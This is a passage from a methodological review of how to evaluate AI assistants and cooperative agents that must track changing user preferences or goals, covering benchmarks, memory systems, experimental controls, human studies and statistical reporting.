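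PrefEval also includes a small test of conflicting preferences. Zhao and colleagues had the user state one preference and later a contradictory one, then checked whether two Claude 3 models followed the later one. The models followed it more often than when the user had stated only that preference. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that conflict can help a model adapt. However, a model could pass by following the latest statement, which fails when the user doesn't state the change.

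*Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents RealPref, a test that varies how directly users reveal their preferences. These range from preferences stated outright to ones the model must infer from experiences the user describes over several sessions. The test has 100 synthetic users and 1,300 preferences, with histories of up to 247,000 tokens. Scores fell as preferences were expressed less directly and as histories grew longer. Even when the total length was unchanged, scores fell when the unrelated conversation came between the preference and the request. Supplying the five most similar earlier turns helped most in the longest histories, which is consistent with retrieval being the problem there.

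Guo and colleagues also warn about multiple-choice questions. Models scored well above chance on these, but much closer to chance when they judged whether a single option was suitable. If a user dislikes something, all three wrong options contain it, so a model can find the right answer by picking the odd one out. HorizonBench's filter removes many such questions, but it also distorts scores, as described above. Open-ended answers avoid the problem but need a judge, which in RealPref is a language model.

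### Profiles that change

PersonaMem, an earlier test, includes users who change over time. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with over 180 simulated histories of up to 60 sessions each. Models had to choose the reply that suited the user's current situation, and the best models of the time scored around 50%.

PersonaMem's main contribution is to test separately whether models know about a change and whether they use it. *Know Me, Respond to Me* reports that models scored 60–70% on recalling facts and tracking how preferences had changed, but 30–50% on working the user's latest situation into a reply. However, PersonaMem has no answer option designated as outdated, so a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model missed the change or never found the preference.

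Later versions of PersonaMem rely on less direct evidence of preferences. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) has 1,000 synthetic users who reveal their preferences only implicitly. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) uses the records of 200 anonymized real people, and about 95% of its evidence comes from implicit behaviour. Real records make the test more realistic, but they bring back the original difficulty, because researchers can't tell from a person's clicks why their taste changed.

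### Memories that are no longer valid

STALE, the source of the example about the cyclist's broken leg, covers facts and routines as well as preferences. Its 400 scenarios come in two types. In one, the new remark concerns the same fact as the old one: a user who lives in Seattle mentions setting up utilities in a new apartment in Portland. In the other, the new remark changes something else that undermines the old fact, as the broken leg does for the commute. Chao and colleagues put three questions to each model about every scenario. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 55.2% overall:

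| Question | Same fact | Linked fact |
|---|---|---|
| Does the old fact still hold? | 92% | 69% |
| A request that assumes it does | 30% | 14% |
| An ordinary request that depends on it | 71% | 55% |

The model usually identified the old fact as outdated when the question raised whether it still held, but it tended to answer as if the fact were current when the user assumed it was. HorizonBench can't detect this weakness because its users never assert the outdated preference in the question.

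The inferences in STALE are often firmer than those in HorizonBench, since a broken leg rules out cycling more surely than a council campaign rules out stories. But some are weaker. In one scenario, a user who had settled in Portland finds a bark scorpion in their boot during a spell of dry heat, and the model is supposed to conclude that they have moved, though they might be on holiday. Human experts reviewed every scenario, but it would still be sensible for a model to ask where the user was.

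STALE also shows most clearly how a system can retrieve new evidence without updating its answer. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, a program that stores notes from past conversations and finds relevant ones for a language model. For ordinary requests, LightMem found the new evidence in 67.8% of cases. In those cases, the model's answer still failed 78.6% of the time.

Part of the problem arose earlier, when LightMem stored the new evidence. The outdated note was among its three closest matches in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those notes as needing an update. Memory then held both the old and new notes, with no indication of which was current.

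Chao and colleagues built an alternative, CUPMem. When new evidence arrives, it looks for older notes that the evidence might affect, including notes on related subjects, and marks each as still valid, outdated, replaced or uncertain. With GPT-4o mini as the language model, CUPMem raised overall accuracy from 8.7% to 68.0%. The gain came mainly from recognizing outdated facts and rejecting requests that assumed them. On ordinary requests, CUPMem scored only 32% and 43% for the two types of scenario, so marking a note as outdated doesn't ensure that the model acts on the change. Chao and colleagues also designed the test, so results on other tests are more informative.

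Other designs differ in what they store. *TransMem* (2026) stores each change as a record of the old preference, its replacement, the reason and the date. *HabitusMem* (2026) points out that overwriting an entry erases the difference between a preference that has changed and one the user merely withdrew. Someone who stops asking for vegan recipes may have started eating meat or may no longer want recipes at all.

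A memory system can also apply a preference too widely. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) compared four memory systems, each with four language models. When the model had to decide, the systems that search for relevant entries rarely supplied the preference that applied. A system that kept preferences in a file chose better, but it also applied them in contexts where they didn't belong. A test that includes only changed preferences would miss that fault.

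Open-ended answers are also hard to score, because a reply can mention both the new preference and the old one, and a checker that looks only for the new one will pass it. Genies' *When Memory Spans Months* describes a measure that scores replies on both the items they should contain and the items they should no longer contain. Three language models judge each item by majority vote, and they agreed with human annotators 88.3% of the time. Under this measure, an assistant that suggests the bus to the user with the broken leg but also adds a scenic cycling route loses credit for the cycling route.

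## Controls for a fair comparison

An assistant may score badly on a test with changing preferences because it adapts poorly or because it is bad at the task itself. A no-change control, which is the same test with the preference held fixed, helps to separate these explanations. If the assistant scores higher in the control, the changes were lowering its score. An unchanged score means the test was measuring some other weakness.

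### Switching the changes off

In *ColorGrid*'s version of this control, described earlier, the reward was about the same whether the goal was fixed or had a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of changing at each step. A simple calculation gives the difference in reward we should have seen if the follower had tracked the goal.

Suppose a follower copies the colour of the leader's last block and reaches a block of that colour three steps later. If the goal changes with probability $p$ at each step, and is equally likely to become either of the other two colours, the copied colour is still the goal with probability

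$$\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}\left(1 - \tfrac{3p}{2}\right)^3.$$

With 1 point for a goal block and −1 for a wrong one, copying is worth this much:

| Chance of a change at each step | Copied colour still right | Average points per block |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 1/48 (the default) | 94% | 0.88 |
| 0.25 | 50% | −0.01 |
| 0.50 | 34% | −0.31 |
| 0.75 | 33% | −0.34 |

A follower that tracked the leader should therefore have earned a full point per block with a fixed goal and nothing at 0.25. If the percentages are instead the chance of redrawing the colour, which can leave it unchanged, that follower would still earn only 0.23 points per block at 0.25. The flat result would be explained if the followers took no blocks or took every block in their path, because the rate of change makes no difference in either case. *ColorGrid*'s followers did both under other reward settings.

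The leader's own score should probably have fallen too, because a block will often stop counting while the leader is still walking towards it. If the pair's total stayed flat, perhaps neither agent was collecting much anyway.

The test can't show how much the changes lower scores in the standard game, because it left out the default rate and every rate it included was too fast to follow. A more useful series of rates would be 0, 1/96, 1/48, 1/24 and 1/12. At the four nonzero rates, a competent leader would take about 27, 14, 7 and 3 blocks before each change. The score of a follower that tracks the changes should fall gradually across the series, while a flat score would again suggest some other problem.

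The goal in the control should stay fixed within an episode but differ between episodes. *ColorGrid* expected its follower to learn to pick up one fixed colour when the goal never switched. If red is the goal in every episode, a follower can learn from its rewards to pick up red and ignore the leader. It would then do very well in the control without inferring anything.

In conversations, the closest equivalent is to run the same task with the user's change of mind removed, as Drift-Bench++ does. HorizonBench's questions about unchanged preferences are a weaker control because they are different questions.

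### Crossing two conditions

A drop in score when the goal starts changing still combines two costs. Even a follower that always sees the goal loses steps when the goal changes, because it may be halfway to a block that no longer counts. A follower that can't see the goal also has to work out what the new one is. To separate these costs, an evaluator can test the follower with the goal told or hidden, and with the goal fixed or changing. These are invented scores for a pair in a game of this kind:

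| | Goal fixed | Goal changing |
|---|---|---|
| Follower told the goal | 50 | 46 |
| Goal hidden from the follower | 44 | 25 |

Hiding a fixed goal costs 6 points, since the follower has to watch the leader before it can help. Changing a visible goal costs 4. If these two costs simply added up, the pair would score 40 with a goal that is both hidden and changing. It scores 25, and the missing 15 points are the cost specific to tracking:

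$$(46 - 25) - (50 - 44) = 15.$$

The subtraction can be badly misleading when a follower fails whenever the goal is hidden. Suppose the pair scores 50 with a fixed goal and 46 with a changing one when the follower is told the goal, and 0 in both hidden conditions. The formula gives $(46 - 0) - (50 - 0) = -4$, which would suggest that tracking a changing goal is easier than inferring a fixed one. But the pair already scored 0 when the hidden goal was fixed, so it had no points left to lose when the goal changed. This could easily happen in *ColorGrid*, where followers with a hidden goal often stopped collecting. The formula is therefore informative only if the follower clearly helps when the goal is hidden but fixed, and an evaluator should publish all four scores so that readers can check.

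Like dynamic regret, the tracking cost includes a part that no follower could avoid. In *ColorGrid*'s default game, a follower has time to take about one more block of the old colour before the leader reveals the new one. That block loses a point instead of gaining one, a difference of two points. With about 2.7 changes per episode, even a follower that copied the leader perfectly would lose roughly 5 points this way.

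The evaluator also has to decide how to train the follower for the four conditions. A follower trained only with fixed goals may learn to settle on the first colour it sees, which works well until the goal changes. Training a separate follower for each condition shows how well a follower can do in that condition, but the four scores then come from different policies. To measure one policy throughout, the evaluator can mix the conditions during training, showing the goal in half of the episodes and changing it in half.

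### Reference agents

An evaluator can learn little from a score of 25 without knowing what the leader would have scored alone. Three reference conditions give scores to compare it with: no helper, a helper that is told the goal, and a simple helper that copies the leader.

Removing the helper takes some care. A trained leader has learned with another agent on the board, and an empty board may confuse it. It's safer to keep a second agent that moves only through empty cells and keeps out of the leader's way. If $S$ is the pair's score with the helper under test, the share of the possible benefit that this helper provides is

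$$\frac{S - S_{\text{none}}}{S_{\text{told}} - S_{\text{none}}}.$$

Continuing the invented example, suppose the leader scores 20 alone after the goal changes. The informed helper raises this to 46, a gain of 26 points. The helper under test raises it to 25, a gain of 5 points, so its share of the informed helper's gain is 19%. A copying helper that raises the score to 40 would have a share of 77%, using a rule that can be stated in one sentence. A negative share means the leader would do better alone.

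The hand-written copying follower in *ColorGrid* outscored all the trained followers, but the conditions were not quite equal. The copier used A* search, a standard method for finding the shortest route between two points, and followed a leader that also used A*. The trained followers worked with a trained leader. The two leaders scored about the same, but one leader's behavior may have been easier to interpret. The A* scores are also averages over 100 random seeds, which fix the random choices in a run, while each trained follower's score comes from a single seed. The copier's lead was large enough that these differences probably don't explain it.

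The copier is a minimum standard, and better play is possible. *ColorGrid* says that its A* search is guaranteed to perform optimally, but this guarantee covers the route to one block, not the order in which to collect several. Suppose an agent has goal blocks one step to its right, two steps to its left, and five steps to its right, all in the same row. If it always goes to the nearest block, it moves right, then left, then right again, and needs 11 steps to collect all three, compared with 9 if it starts with the block on the left.

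The search, as *ColorGrid* describes it, is also based only on distance, so an agent taking the shortest route may cross a block of the wrong colour and lose a point. Two agents that each go for the nearest block can also end up chasing the same one.

The copier also changes colour only after the leader collects a block. A follower that read the leader's direction could switch a few steps sooner, for example when the leader walks past two red blocks towards a blue one. *ColorGrid* mentions a still stronger reference, an agent that knows where and when new blocks will appear and what colour they will be. No real follower could match it, so it would serve only as an upper limit.

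Conversation tests can use equally simple baselines, such as an assistant that always follows the latest preference the user stated. If this assistant scores as well as a sophisticated memory system, the test probably contains few preference changes that an assistant has to infer.

### The same partners for every assistant

The assistants in a comparison should all face the same partners, and none should have trained with any of them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a set of test partners in *ZSC-Eval* for zero-shot coordination, in which an agent must cooperate immediately with partners it has never met. Researchers often create test partners by the same method as the training partners, which makes the test too familiar to the agents. Pairing the competing agents with one another is no better, because some then meet partners they trained with.

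*ZSC-Eval* gives each test partner a quirk by adding a private reward. In *Overcooked*, for example, one partner might gain points for picking up onions and another lose points for delivering soup. The toolkit also trains a best response to each partner, meaning the agent that scores highest with that partner.

Partners can behave differently and still call for the same response, in which case one strategy passes the whole test. *ZSC-Eval* therefore picks partners whose best responses differ. It describes each best response by a list $\theta_i$ of how often events such as picking up a plate occur, and measures the diversity of a set of partners as

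$$\text{BR-Div} = \det(K), \qquad K_{ij} = \theta_i \cdot \theta_j.$$

With two partners and lists scaled to length 1, the determinant is 0 if the best responses are identical and 1 if they have no events in common. If their similarity is 0.6, the determinant is $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$. In *Overcooked*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues generated up to 194 candidate partners and kept up to 30, including some half-trained versions to vary skill.

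Some partners are easier to score with than others. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026), a study of an agent that adapts to new partners, found that in one kitchen the best response to one partner scored 40, while the best response to another scored 140. A score of 40 would be perfect with the first partner and poor with the second. *ZSC-Eval* corrects for this by dividing an agent's score with each partner by the best response's score with that partner. Its measure, BR-Prox, averages the middle half of these ratios.

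To check the toolkit, Wang, Zhang and colleagues ranked five methods by how well they played with people, using 145 participants, and compared this ranking with the rankings that different test partners gave. A correlation of 1 means the same order:

| Test partners | Coordination Ring kitchen | Counter Circuit kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| *ZSC-Eval* | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Agents that imitate people | 0.90 | 0.60 |
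| Agents trained with copies of themselves | 0.70 | 0.10 |

With only five methods, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1.00 to 0.90, so small differences in the table mean little. The correlation of 0.10 is harder to dismiss, because in that kitchen the results with self-trained partners barely predicted which method would work best with people.

The partners in *ZSC-Eval* keep their quirks for the whole episode, so they would not test tracking unless modified. The leaders in a tracking test should change goals and differ in how they reveal the change. For example, one leader might walk straight to the nearest goal block while another takes detours. The evaluator can also train two best-response agents for each leader, one that sees the goal and one that doesn't. Dividing a follower's score by the informed agent's score shows how far the follower is from perfect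 knowledge, and dividing it by the uninformed agent's score shows how much of the available evidence the follower uses.

### The same budget for every method

A new training method can beat an old one because its inventors spent longer tuning it. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library released in September, compares methods for training agents to work with unfamiliar partners and tries to remove this advantage. All the methods use the same network architecture, and each gets the same number of tuning attempts, up to 140 combinations of settings such as the learning rate. The library chooses the best combination using partners that appear in neither training nor the final test. Otherwise, a method could look good because someone had tuned it to the test partners.

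Methods that do the same job train for the same number of steps. Those that have to create their own training partners get 195 million steps in total, and those that are given partners get 30 million. Both totals double in a kitchen where agents learn more slowly.

Under these conditions, no method came first in every game. Fictitious Co-Play, a simple method from 2021, was among the strongest overall, although researchers had developed several of its rivals to overcome its supposed weaknesses. *JaxAHT* suggests that earlier comparisons may have controlled the training budget less strictly. This explanation is speculative because the test partners also differed, but the possibility is a good reason to distrust a new method that had more training than the old one.

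The library also includes tests of two methods that add an explicit model of the partner to ordinary PPO training. One, MeLIBA, clearly improved scores in the *Overcooked* kitchens, where the two cooks need to take different roles. Neither helped in a game about gathering food, and both did markedly worse than plain PPO in a small version of the card game Hanabi. The effect of an added loss for predicting the leader's goal could also vary by game, so a gain in one game isn't enough to recommend it for others.

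*JaxAHT* also found a problem with best responses. It trained each one with a single partner for 10 million steps, but agents trained with many partners sometimes scored higher with that partner. No agent can outscore a true best response, so the training had failed to find one in those cases. *JaxAHT* suggests that experience with varied partners transfers to difficult ones. For its final results, it raised each reference score to the highest that any agent had achieved with that partner. Studies that skip this correction may report ratios that are too high, especially for partners that are hard to learn with.

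Giving every method the same number of tuning attempts doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either, because 140 attempts cover a much smaller share of the possible combinations for a method with ten settings than for one with three. But an equal limit is still better than letting each inventor tune for as long as they like.

### Separating memory from inference

A follower that keeps serving an old goal may have missed the leader's new behaviour, or noticed it but failed to replace what it had stored. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can replace a memory in tasks that require almost no inference.

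The Endless T-Maze is a chain of corridors. At the start of each corridor, the agent sees a cue for whether to turn left or right at the far end. The cue then disappears, and a new one replaces it in the next corridor, so the agent has to overwrite the old cue each time. A maze with only one corridor serves as a no-change control for memory, because the agent only has to remember a single cue.

Shchendrigin and colleagues compared several kinds of memory and an agent with none, training ten copies of each. The LSTM is a recurrent layer with a "forget gate", which learns when to erase old information. GTrXL is a transformer, and FFM and SHM are newer designs with a more structured store. The table shows how often each agent completed the whole maze, with corridors up to 10 steps long:

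| Corridors | Corridor length | LSTM | FFM | SHM | GTrXL | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always 10 | 100% | 100% | 84% | 43% | 50% |
| 3 | Always 10 | 100% | 100% | 93% | 17% | 16% |
| 1 | Random | 100% | 100% | 91% | 57% | 24% |
| 3 | Random | 98% | 0% | 6% | 16% | 0% |

An agent that reached every junction and guessed would complete one corridor 50% of the time and three corridors 12.5% of the time. GTrXL was already close to guessing with one corridor, so its low score with three doesn't show whether it can overwrite a cue. In contrast, FFM and SHM could hold a cue in a single corridor and replace it when corridors had a constant length, but they failed when the timing became unpredictable.

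Shchendrigin and colleagues conclude that success depends on a learned ability to forget, and further tests support this, since a recurrent network without gates did worse than two networks with them. But FFM's 0% is lower than guessing would give. An agent that confused old and new cues would sometimes turn the right way by luck, so something more general probably went wrong in FFM's training.

A second set of tasks, Color-Cubes, is closer to a household job. The agent has to remember where coloured cubes are while some of them jump to new places. Every agent scored zero on the two harder versions, so those versions can't be used to rank them. On the easiest version, the LSTM scored 52% while three other designs scored 100%, so the LSTM isn't the best memory for every task.

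*ColorGrid*'s follower uses an LSTM when the goal is hidden. An LSTM can learn to overwrite a cue, so the type of memory probably didn't cause the follower's poor performance. An evaluator could check by showing the follower the goal colour for one step whenever it changes and then hiding it again. If the follower does well with this brief cue and badly without it, it can store and replace a goal but can't infer one from the leader. If it also fails with the cue, the problem is in its memory, movement or training.

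Keeping more episodes in memory can also lower an agent's score. The agent in *CooT* reads its recent episodes with a partner and predicts the best response, without updating its parameters. Its average score in one kitchen was 33.9 with one episode in memory, 41.1 with five and 36.0 with seven. Wang, Chuang and colleagues attribute the decline to outdated episodes.

The agent's partner was also switched, without warning, for one with different habits. Across six such switches, the agent took between one and six episodes to reach its usual score with the new partner. Its memory holds five episodes, so by the sixth nothing from the old partner remains. In the slowest cases, the agent may have recovered only because the old evidence had expired. One control would be to repeat the test, wiping the memory at each switch. If the agent then recovers faster, its old memories were slowing its adaptation.

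### When people learn too

People get better at working with an assistant, which makes later versions of the assistant look better than they are. In *Overcooked*, people learned to work around inflexible agents. When a study improves an assistant over several weeks, researchers can't tell from the scores alone how much of the gain came from the assistant and how much from people learning to use it.

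Suhr and Artzi show how to separate them in *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (2023). They used CerealBar, a game in which two players move around a shared 3D world and collect sets of matching cards. A person led by typing instructions, and an AI follower carried them out. The person could press a button at any time to approve or disapprove of the follower's actions. After each round of games, they retrained the follower on this feedback and used it in the next round.

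Over eleven rounds and 46,573 instructions, the share of instructions that the follower carried out correctly rose from 66.7% to 82.1%. But the instructions people gave also changed. The share that named exactly one card rose from 81.5% to 88.7%, and there were fewer instructions that named several cards, which are harder to follow than those that name one.

Suhr and Artzi then brought back the first follower and ran it alongside the last one. Players were paired at random with one or the other and didn't know which. The first follower now got 70.4% right, although it hadn't changed, and the last got 83.6%.

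| | Original rounds | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| First follower | 66.7% | 70.4% |
| Last follower | 82.1% | 83.6% |
| Difference | 15.4 points | 13.2 points |

The 15.4-point rise that Suhr and Artzi report includes the users' learning, although they present it as improvement beyond what user adaptation explains. The better estimate of the follower's own improvement is 13.2 points. The first follower's gain of 3.7 points comes from the users and is about a fifth of the full rise from 66.7% to 83.6%.

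Even the 13.2-point gain may not come entirely from the follower. Players who had spent weeks with later versions may have learned to give instructions in a way that suited those versions. Repeating the comparison with newcomers would show whether the gain depends on that experience. CerealBar also gives the follower explicit instructions, so the study measures how well the follower carries out requests, not how well it infers a change in preferences.

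*CooT*'s human study is a good model for comparing several assistants. Each of 36 participants played with four agents in random order, for eight rounds in a row with each. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which agent was which, and the screen identified the agents only by colour. Eight rounds give an agent time to adapt, whereas participants in the *ZSC-Eval* study played one round with each agent in each kitchen. The random order spreads the effects of practice and fatigue across the agents.

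The *CooT* agent averaged 63.5 points (margin of error 9.5), and the next best averaged 53.0 (margin of error 5.1), so the lead is uncertain. The participants' opinions are clearer. Of the 36 participants, 18 chose *CooT* as the best partner, and about nine would have done so if they had chosen at random.

Two changes would adapt this design to tracking. Within a block of eight rounds, the person and the agent learn about each other, so a rising score could be due to either. Comparing the agent with a version that forgets everything after each round would show how much its memory contributes. The participants' goal also stayed the same throughout. An experimenter could change it after round four in a randomly chosen half of the blocks. The other blocks would show how much people improve in rounds five to eight without a change in goal.

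Four agents can be ordered in 24 ways, so randomly assigning orders to 36 people can easily put one agent last more often than the others. Using four orders that together put every agent in each position once, with nine people per order, avoids this.

### Scores and what people like

People may not want to work with the assistant that scores best. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, had 287 people play a game in which they and an AI agent caught moving targets for a shared score. Each person played with two of five agents, rated them and chose a favourite, once with few targets on the screen and once with many, in either order.

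One agent, called Ignorant, planned its own best route and ignored which target the person was chasing. When targets were scarce, it produced the highest team score, but people chose it in only 20% of its pairings. Another agent, Omit, used the same planner but left alone any target the person was about to catch. This lowered the team score only slightly, and people chose Omit 65% of the time.

Mayer and colleagues then tried to predict which of two agents people would choose. Measures from the game, such as each player's score and how often the agent took a target the person was after, predicted the choice 62% of the time. The ratings predicted it 81–84% of the time. The ratings had an advantage, since people gave them just before choosing, and someone who has called an agent fun to play with has nearly made the choice already. Even so, the game measures were only 12 percentage points better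 than the 50% expected by chance. People's own scores and the agent's scores had no clear effect on the choice, but people preferred agents whose scores were close to theirs.

In the *ZSC-Eval* study, by contrast, participants' rankings generally agreed with the scores. Its agents may have differed more in basic competence, and most people dislike an agent that blocks the corridor. Payment may also matter. Mayer and colleagues paid everyone the same amount, while participants in the *ZSC-Eval* study earned more if they performed well, which gave them a reason to like agents that raised their scores.

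A tracking test should collect both performance measures and people's ratings, and report them separately. A follower that switches quickly to the new goal could still annoy the person by grabbing the block they wanted. Another could be slow to switch but pleasant to work with, and a favourable rating would hide its slowness. One of Mayer and colleagues' rating items, which asked whether the bot understood the person's intentions, comes close to measuring tracking. It helped to predict people's choices with both few and many targets. Asking it just before and just after a change of goal would show whether people notice when an assistant falls behind.

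## Repeated runs, checkpoints and other released materials

Training a follower twice with the same code can produce two different followers. The network starts from random weights, the boards are random, and chance results early in training affect what the follower tries next. A seed fixes these random choices, so a single training run gives one possible result without showing how common it is.

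Suppose one run produces a follower that takes no blocks. Even if only 5% of runs ended that way, a single run would still show it one time in 20. If $n$ runs out of $n$ end the same way, the lowest rate $p$ that remains plausible by the usual 95% standard is the solution of

$$p^n = 0.05.$$

This gives 5% for one run, 37% for three and 74% for ten. Testing the same follower on thousands more boards doesn't change these figures, because it measures that follower more precisely but doesn't show what the next training run would produce.

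### What ColorGrid's seeds can support

*ColorGrid* trained one follower for each of its three reward settings, all with seed 0. Repeated runs would probably look similar in the generous and harsh settings, because a follower that ignores the leader does best by taking every block in the generous setting and none in the harsh one. In the middle setting, random picks earn zero on average, so chance differences early in training could change what the follower learns. The most encouraging result, a follower that often took the right colour, came from this setting and so has the least support.

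The table of training aids reports averages over three seeds but not how much the runs varied. If runs of each method have a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/3}$ and is significant at the 5% level only if it exceeds about $2.3s$. Raising the penalty gradually added 49.5 points when the prediction loss was used, which would be significant even if $s$ were 21. The prediction loss added 16 points when the penalty was raised gradually, which would be significant only if $s$ were 7 or less.

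A collapsed run could easily make $s$ larger than that. With the gradual penalty, the average was 48.8 with the prediction loss and 32.8 without it. Two runs that score 48.8 and one that collapses to zero would average 32.5, nearly the same as the average without the loss. The prediction loss may therefore improve every run, prevent an occasional collapse, or do neither, because if one of the six runs collapsed by chance, it was equally likely to be in either group. Publishing the six scores would show whether a run collapsed.

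The search-based agents' scores are averages over 100 seeds, which vary only the boards and the goal changes because these agents don't learn. These averages are precise, but a comparison with a trained follower is only as reliable as the follower's single run.

*ColorGrid* describes its work as exploratory and says it chose to run many experiments rather than use many seeds for each. Repeating the reward comparison properly would take a lot of computing time but is feasible. Each run takes about 44 hours, so ten runs in each setting would take about eight weeks on one graphics processor, or less than a week on ten.

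### When three runs are enough

The number of runs needed depends on how much they vary. Zhang and colleagues ran each agent in Drift-Bench++ three times and reported the standard deviations. Here a run repeats the same tasks with the same finished language model, so the variation comes from the conversations and not from training. The table compares success after a change for the agent that never asks questions and the one that asks whenever a request seems unclear:

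| Environment | No Ask | Just Ask | Difference | Standard error | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 45.9 ± 0.6 | 48.8 ± 0.7 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.006 |
| Retail | 33.3 ± 1.3 | 56.1 ± 1.7 | 22.9 | 1.3 | below 0.001 |
| Airline | 28.7 ± 7.2 | 40.8 ± 7.0 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 0.10 |

For the airline tasks, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{7.17^2}{3} + \frac{6.95^2}{3}} \approx 5.8.$$

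The 12-point gain on the airline tasks is 2.1 times its standard error. With only three runs on each side, a gain at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten if asking questions made no difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 28. The 3-point gain on WebShop is therefore better established.

If the runs keep varying this much, about seven per agent would give a better than 80% chance of confirming a 12-point difference. If both agents used the same three seeds, comparing them seed by seed could remove some of the noise without more runs, but this requires the score of every run.

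### A protocol for cooperative agents

Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, examined 75 papers from 2016 to 2022 on cooperative learning agents. A third of the papers gave no proper measure of uncertainty. Reported scores for QMIX, a popular training method, differed widely on the same StarCraft map, even between papers that matched in game version, training time and every other detail they reported.

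The choice of tasks could also change the result. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed published data from 14 StarCraft maps, where QMIX clearly beat an older method called VDN. When they kept only six maps, two from each difficulty level, the methods performed equally well, but VDN learned faster.

Their protocol has five main steps:

1. Train each method ten times with different seeds.
2. Pause training every 10,000 steps and test the current policy on 32 episodes.
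3. Take the best policy found during training and test it again on 320 episodes.
4. Report averages with 95% confidence intervals. To combine several tasks, rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1 and average the middle half of them.
5. Publish the code, every setting and the raw scores.

Averaging the middle half of runs keeps one extreme result from dominating the score, but it can hide collapsed runs, the failure that matters most in games like *ColorGrid*. With ten runs on one task, it drops the lowest two and a half, so the score would leave out two followers that collapsed. The protocol also includes performance profiles, which show the share of runs above each score and would reveal the collapses, as would a simple count of collapsed runs.

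Recent papers follow parts of the protocol. Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared 11 training methods on cooperative games, including three *Overcooked* kitchens. They cite the protocol's warnings about relying on a single benchmark but use fewer seeds and narrower intervals:

| | Gorsane and colleagues | Papadopoulos and colleagues | *ColorGrid* |
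|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 10 | 5 | 1 or 3 |
| Policy scored | Best, tested again | Best in late training | Final |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval | 75% interval | None given |

With five runs, a 75% interval is about half as wide as a 95% interval, so results look more certain at a glance. These papers are examples, so they can't show how common each practice is today.

One entry in the 2025 benchmark shows why raw scores are useful. Papadopoulos and colleagues report a score of 86.67 ± 122.57 for the QPLEX method in the smallest kitchen. Three runs that scored 260, 0 and 0 would have exactly this mean and standard deviation, although the paper describes five seeds and 75% intervals. If those were the scores, the method did well once and failed twice, and no run scored near the average.

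### How choosing a checkpoint raises the score

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's parameters saved during training. Training produces many checkpoints, so researchers have to decide which one to score. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested each policy on 100 episodes every 50,000 steps. For each seed, they took the policy that scored best late in training, then reported the average score over the seeds.

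Picking the highest of many test scores favours lucky tests as well as good policies. Suppose a policy has stopped improving, so that every checkpoint would average 50 points over unlimited episodes, but each test is off by about 5 points in either direction. The highest of 50 such test scores will be around 61.

The bonus is larger when the tests are noisier, so it can also reverse a ranking. A steadier method with a true average of 52 and an error of only 1 point per test would have a reported score of about 54, below the worse method's 61.

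A second test removes this bonus if it uses new episodes. In the example, the chosen policy would then score about 50 again. The protocol from Gorsane and colleagues includes 320 extra episodes for this purpose. A checkpoint that is really better than its neighbours will keep its lead in the second test and can fairly be reported.

The setup Papadopoulos and colleagues describe doesn't include a second test. Their largest differences are probably reliable anyway, because averaging 100 episodes removes much of the noise and some methods scored zero where others scored 280. Close results are less reliable. *ColorGrid*'s table of training aids avoids this problem by scoring every run after 80 million steps, though a method whose performance fluctuates can happen to be at a low point then.

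In *MARL-BattleGrounds*, Hawili, Altmann and colleagues (2026) split the maps of a team combat game into separate sets, with 42 for training, five for choosing a checkpoint and five for the final test. For each method, they ran 256 new games with each of three checkpoints, the two that had done best in routine checks and the last one saved, and kept the best.

A test of tracking can do the same with boards and schedules of goal changes. The evaluator should also decide in advance which score will be used to choose the checkpoint, since the one with the highest total reward may not recover fastest after a goal change. Trying 20 prompts on the test conversations and reporting only the best result is the equivalent mistake with a language model.

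### How many tasks a comparison needs

Repeating a run on the same tasks doesn't show whether different tasks would have given a different winner. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) studied the related question of how much of a benchmark an evaluator must run to reach the same verdict as with the whole benchmark. Huang took finished results for pairs of language-model agents, revealed them task by task in many different orders, and checked what verdict an evaluator would have reached from a partial run.

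A share of the tasks counted as enough if it met three conditions. At most 5% of the verdicts in each direction could be wrong, at most 5% could come before the run had covered every group of tasks in proportion, and at most 25% of comparisons could remain undecided. The answers for which agent scored higher, by any margin, varied enormously:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (using apps) | 585 | 15% |
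| τ-bench (customer service) | 278 | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | About 500 | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite (software repair) | 300 | More than 95% |

On SWE-bench Lite, conclusions drawn from partial runs were rarely wrong, but 27% of comparisons remained undecided even with 95% of the tasks. Running 55% of the tasks was enough to determine whether one agent led by more than 5 points, and 35% was enough for a lead of more than 10 points.

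Running the cheapest tasks first was a poor way to save money. On τ-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks cost only 11.5% as much as the full set, but it never covered the three service areas in proportion and led to several wrong verdicts. The τ-bench results are the weakest part of the analysis because they include only four agents.

Huang's method assumes the full benchmark's results are correct, so it can't show whether the same agent would win on new tasks. It still suggests that a shortened test of how well assistants track changing preferences should keep each kind of change, such as dropped requirements, altered values and new tasks, in the same proportion as the full test. Evaluators should also count changes instead of conversations, since some conversations contain none. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 50% one, they need about 385 independent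 changes per assistant, more than the 208 airline cases in Drift-Bench++ can supply.

### What a saved agent is good for

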